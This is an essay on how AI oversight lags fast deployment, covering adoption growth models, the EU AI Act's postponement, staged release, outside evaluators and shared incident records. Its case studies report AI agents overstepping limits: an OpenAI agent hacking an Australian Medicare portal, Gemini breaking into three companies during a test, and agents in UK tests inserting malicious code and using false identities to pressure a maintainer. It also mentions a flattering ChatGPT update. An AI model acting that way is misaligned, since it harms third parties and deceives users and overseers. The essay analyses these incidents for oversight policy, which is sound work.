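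Regulators can act more easily against a supplier that competitors share than against separate agents that watch only public prices, because those agents exchange no confidential data and have no common supplier to sue. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, and alleged that it combined competing landlords' confidential data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current non-public data to recommend rents.

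Some competition authorities can act without finding that anyone broke the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if a feature of that market harms competition. Germany's cartel office gained a similar power in 2023 for significant and continuing disruptions of competition. These powers fit slow, joint harm better than a cartel case does, because they address the state of a market and don't require a guilty firm. The authority would still have to show harm to competition, and its measures would impose costs on companies that had followed the rules.

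## What happens when deployment moves faster than oversight

The power to change a whole market helps only if the authority uses it in time. Before a company or authority acts to stop a slow harm, people have to notice it, attribute it to a cause, and debate what to do. Use of the product often keeps growing in the meantime.

If N₀ people use a product when the harm begins, and use doubles every d months, the number of users after t months is:

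N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a companion app has 1 million users when it begins to isolate some of them, and its user base doubles every six months. It takes six months for someone to notice the isolation, six to attribute it to the app, four to debate a remedy and two to apply it. By the time the remedy is in place, 18 months have passed and the app has 8 million users. If its user base doubled only once a year, it would have about 2.8 million.

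Over the 18 months, people use the app for about 61 million user-months, more than half of them in the last six months. An agency that finished in 12 months would cut the total to about 26 million. In this model, saving a month on debate lowers the total as much as saving a month on detection, though in practice rushing attribution may prolong the debate.

Growth eventually slows because a product that most people already use cannot double its number of users again. An agency that starts oversight late may therefore see little further growth, but only because most of the exposure has already begun.

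Fast deployment also leaves researchers without a good untreated comparison group. If the share of a town's residents who use the app rises from 10% to 80% in 18 months, a random sample of 1,000 people would still include about 200 non-users, enough for many comparisons, but they would no longer be typical. They may be older or poorer than the users, or they may have tried the app and stopped because it made them feel worse. The app may also affect them indirectly, for instance because their friends now call less often. Researchers also cannot go back and ask people how lonely they were before the app arrived.

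### How quickly agents and companions are spreading

Exposure depends on *adoption* (how many people use a system and how much), not directly on *capability* (what the system can do). A model's test scores can double without attracting any new users, and a mediocre chatbot that flatters people can reach millions. But when a company updates an assistant that 100 million people already use, all of them encounter the new behaviour within days.

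Adoption of agents has been fast in 2026. Matias and Zhang report that Muse, a system for agents that Meta released in September, quickly passed four million users. The Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda published in July (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), puts the growth in revenue from the most advanced models at over 400% in a year. The number of people exposed to these models has probably grown more slowly, because revenue also rises when existing customers buy more.

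OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, according to Bengio and colleagues. Interest in a free program does not show how many agents are running, however. Agent networks may also be spreading more slowly than agents themselves, since the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose.

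Companions are harder to count because a general assistant becomes a companion when someone uses it as one. A 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Those figures are more than a year old, and they don't measure how many teenagers depend on one.

### The Medicare breach

News of even a sudden event can take months to reach the people who need to know. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

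| What happened | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves non-public data from the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
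| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The public learns of it | 24 September | 97 |

Some reports count 84 days to the email because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach occurred.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. It attributed the delay before the email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI documented the weakness, and another attacker could have exploited it in that time.

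The notice was inaccurate despite the extra time. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that on 29 September the company said the model had retrieved some. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that he supported mandatory reporting of breaches. An early notice can mislead, so the sender has to correct it as the investigation continues.

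The government lost time too. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff rated the incident as low-impact, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email. Dedicated legislation is not expected until 2027.

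This case was comparatively easy because one developer held the records of one agent that had broken into one portal. Even so, 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach. For a slow harm, that delay could easily be several years.

### Google's silence over Gemini

Google's delay had a different cause. In May 2026 its Gemini model broke into three companies during a hacking test run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini's target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and that Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two.

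Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had by then informed the three companies and federal authorities. Google considered a public statement unnecessary because Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped once it identified the companies as real.

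That argument is fair if only the three companies needed to know. But other evaluators might have checked their own set-ups sooner if Google had spoken publicly in July, because the same faults in Irregular's tests had led to similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When each company decides its own case is too minor to publish, outsiders cannot see that the cases are part of a pattern.

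### Europe postpones its rules

Most duties for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

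The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons for the postponement: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* quotes the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who thought the postponement was inevitable because companies could hardly have met the original date.

Critics disagree about what the EU should do with the extra time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay does not fix this. By contrast, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, want the new standards to cover agents before the duties begin, because legislators drafted the Act before highly capable agents existed. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose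 models acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact but gives developers no guidance on reducing them.

If use of a high-risk system doubled every six months, it would grow more than sixfold during the 16-month postponement and sixteenfold during the 24-month one. Use of many such systems will grow far more slowly, and hiring software was already common. The postponements are useful only if standards bodies and authorities finish their work before the new dates.

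Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, was not itself postponed. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and gives later dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so until that section applies, the reporting duty probably applies to no one. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, and a regulator might read it differently.

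The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish even a draft until 26 September, about eight weeks late. The postponement leaves time to add the cumulative and multi-agent harms that Fernández Ashman and colleagues found missing from the guidelines, though it doesn't itself change their content. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, AI in machinery leaves the full high-risk regime, and the Commission must write the Article 73 duties into the machinery rules separately.

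Reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models still apply, as does the duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Office has also gained exclusive supervision of some products built on these models. When a national authority asks the Office to act on one of these products, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. At the growth rate in the example, use would rise by about 60% in four months.

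### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma behind such delays. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with motor cars.

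Collingridge's own answer was that when people cannot foresee a technology's effects, they should choose designs that are easy to correct and keep looking for mistakes. Software seems well suited to this. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and began reversing it three days later. But users can become attached to software even when it is easy to change. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, that August, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

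Other scholars hope to reduce this ignorance by exploring possible effects in advance. This can work when researchers already understand the mechanism. For example, Calvano and colleagues simulated collusion between learning programs years before companies could let language-model agents set prices. This approach works less well for effects that depend on how people will live with a product, which researchers cannot learn from simulated users.

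Defenders of "permissionless innovation", a phrase associated with the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, would let companies launch products freely and rely on courts and competition to deal with harms once they appear. Early fears about a technology are often wrong, and rules based on them can keep useful products from people for years. But courts and competition are unusually weak remedies for slow harms, because a court needs an identifiable injury and someone who is liable for it.

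The dilemma is also less absolute than it sounds, because knowledge grows and control weakens only gradually. There may be a period with enough evidence to justify a modest measure and enough control to apply it. An agency can lengthen that period by gathering evidence earlier or slowing adoption.

### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a company offers a product to a limited group and expands only after passing a checkpoint. If the companion app in the example had to stay at 1 million users until an 18-month study was complete, exposure during the study would be 18 million user-months instead of 61 million. Bengio and colleagues identify as a research priority trials of mental-health effects, with a gradual roll-out "as in clinical trials".

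A pre-release check protects people only if it measures the right thing. Flattery, for example, is almost bound to pass a test of user satisfaction. Before OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made its model more flattering, it tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because the results were favourable.

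Medicine also provides evidence for the objection that checkpoints delay useful products. In 1962, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half, and he blamed the law for most of the decline. Others pointed out that the decline had started before the law and also occurred in other countries. Stopping the app at 1 million users would likewise deprive up to 7 million people of a product that might have proved harmless.

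Waiting is easier for a rich company than for a start-up that needs sales to survive. An agency could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the first checkpoint only once a new feature has, say, 500,000 users, a number most start-ups would never reach. A limit set as a percentage of each company's users would instead favor large companies, since 5% of a large company's customers might be 40 million people.

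### Monitoring agreed before launch

An agency can also let a product launch but decide beforehand what the company will measure, who will see the results and what happens if they are bad. A survey taken before launch provides a baseline that nobody can collect afterward.

The American drug Makena shows why the agreement needs deadlines. The FDA approved it in 2011 to reduce premature births, on condition that its maker ran a further trial to confirm the benefit. In 2019, the trial showed no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023. In late 2022, Congress allowed the agency to require that such trials be under way before it approves a drug.

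This measure is less likely than staged release to slow useful products, because people can use the product while the study runs. It can still favour large firms, since a survey of 10,000 users costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google. A public body could run one shared panel for the whole industry and charge companies according to their revenue.

### Rules with review dates

Legislators can give a rule an expiry date or require a review after a fixed period. The AI Act already requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also extended that list to AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Grok deepfake scandal. Legislators can therefore amend even a large law quickly, at least when the victims are identifiable and the harm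 is obvious. A review of a slow harm would need agreed measurements to lead to such a quick amendment.

Companies can also time their lobbying to review dates. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports that major American and European technology firms had pressed Brussels to ease the Act. Frequent changes are hardest on small firms without a legal department. One remedy is to set each review's date and the evidence it will consider in advance, and leave the rule unchanged between reviews.

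### Regulators with enough staff

Several of these delays came from a shortage of staff rather than of powers. The preamble to the EU's new regulation says the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it leaves the number to the budget process.

Regulators with enough staff can approve products faster. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing drug applications. The agency hired more reviewers, and typical approval times roughly halved over the following decade. But the fees came with review deadlines, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in a 2008 study that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An agency funded by industry fees may also hesitate to offend the companies that pay them. Funding AI oversight through general taxation would avoid that problem,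 and setting fees in proportion to revenue would at least keep them low for small firms.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator may see problems that no single developer can, as Irregular did when the same faults affected four companies' models, but it can also create problems. Sabin reports, citing an unnamed source, that developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for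 ordinary products.

An evaluator that depends on the company it checks may also be reluctant to report bad news. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, with spot checks on their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A similar fund for AI evaluations could charge small developers less, which would partly answer the objection that only large laboratories can afford evaluations. But most evaluations are short and happen before release. To detect dependence or rising prices, evaluators would need access to months of data from real use.

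### Shared international records

A single country may have too few cases of a harm to notice a pattern. After the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, ten countries began pooling reports of suspected side effects in 1968 through a World Health Organization programme. More than 150 countries now take part, so a rare reaction reported only once or twice in each country can be recognised from the combined reports.

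Eurasia Review's article proposes a short common record for incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its task. The record would state what the agent was supposed to do, which tools it had, what it did instead, how people stopped it, whom it affected, and under what conditions testing resumed. The article concedes that careful reporting could cost so much that only the largest laboratories could manage it, and suggests common templates and shared facilities. Companies could send confidential technical details to regulators and publish only a summary, so that the public record would not help attackers either.

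This record would have suited the Medicare and Gemini breaches, but it would be empty for a slow harm, because no agent has exceeded its task. Countries that wanted to compare the effects of AI companions would instead have to share survey results, and ask users and non-users the same questions before the products became common.
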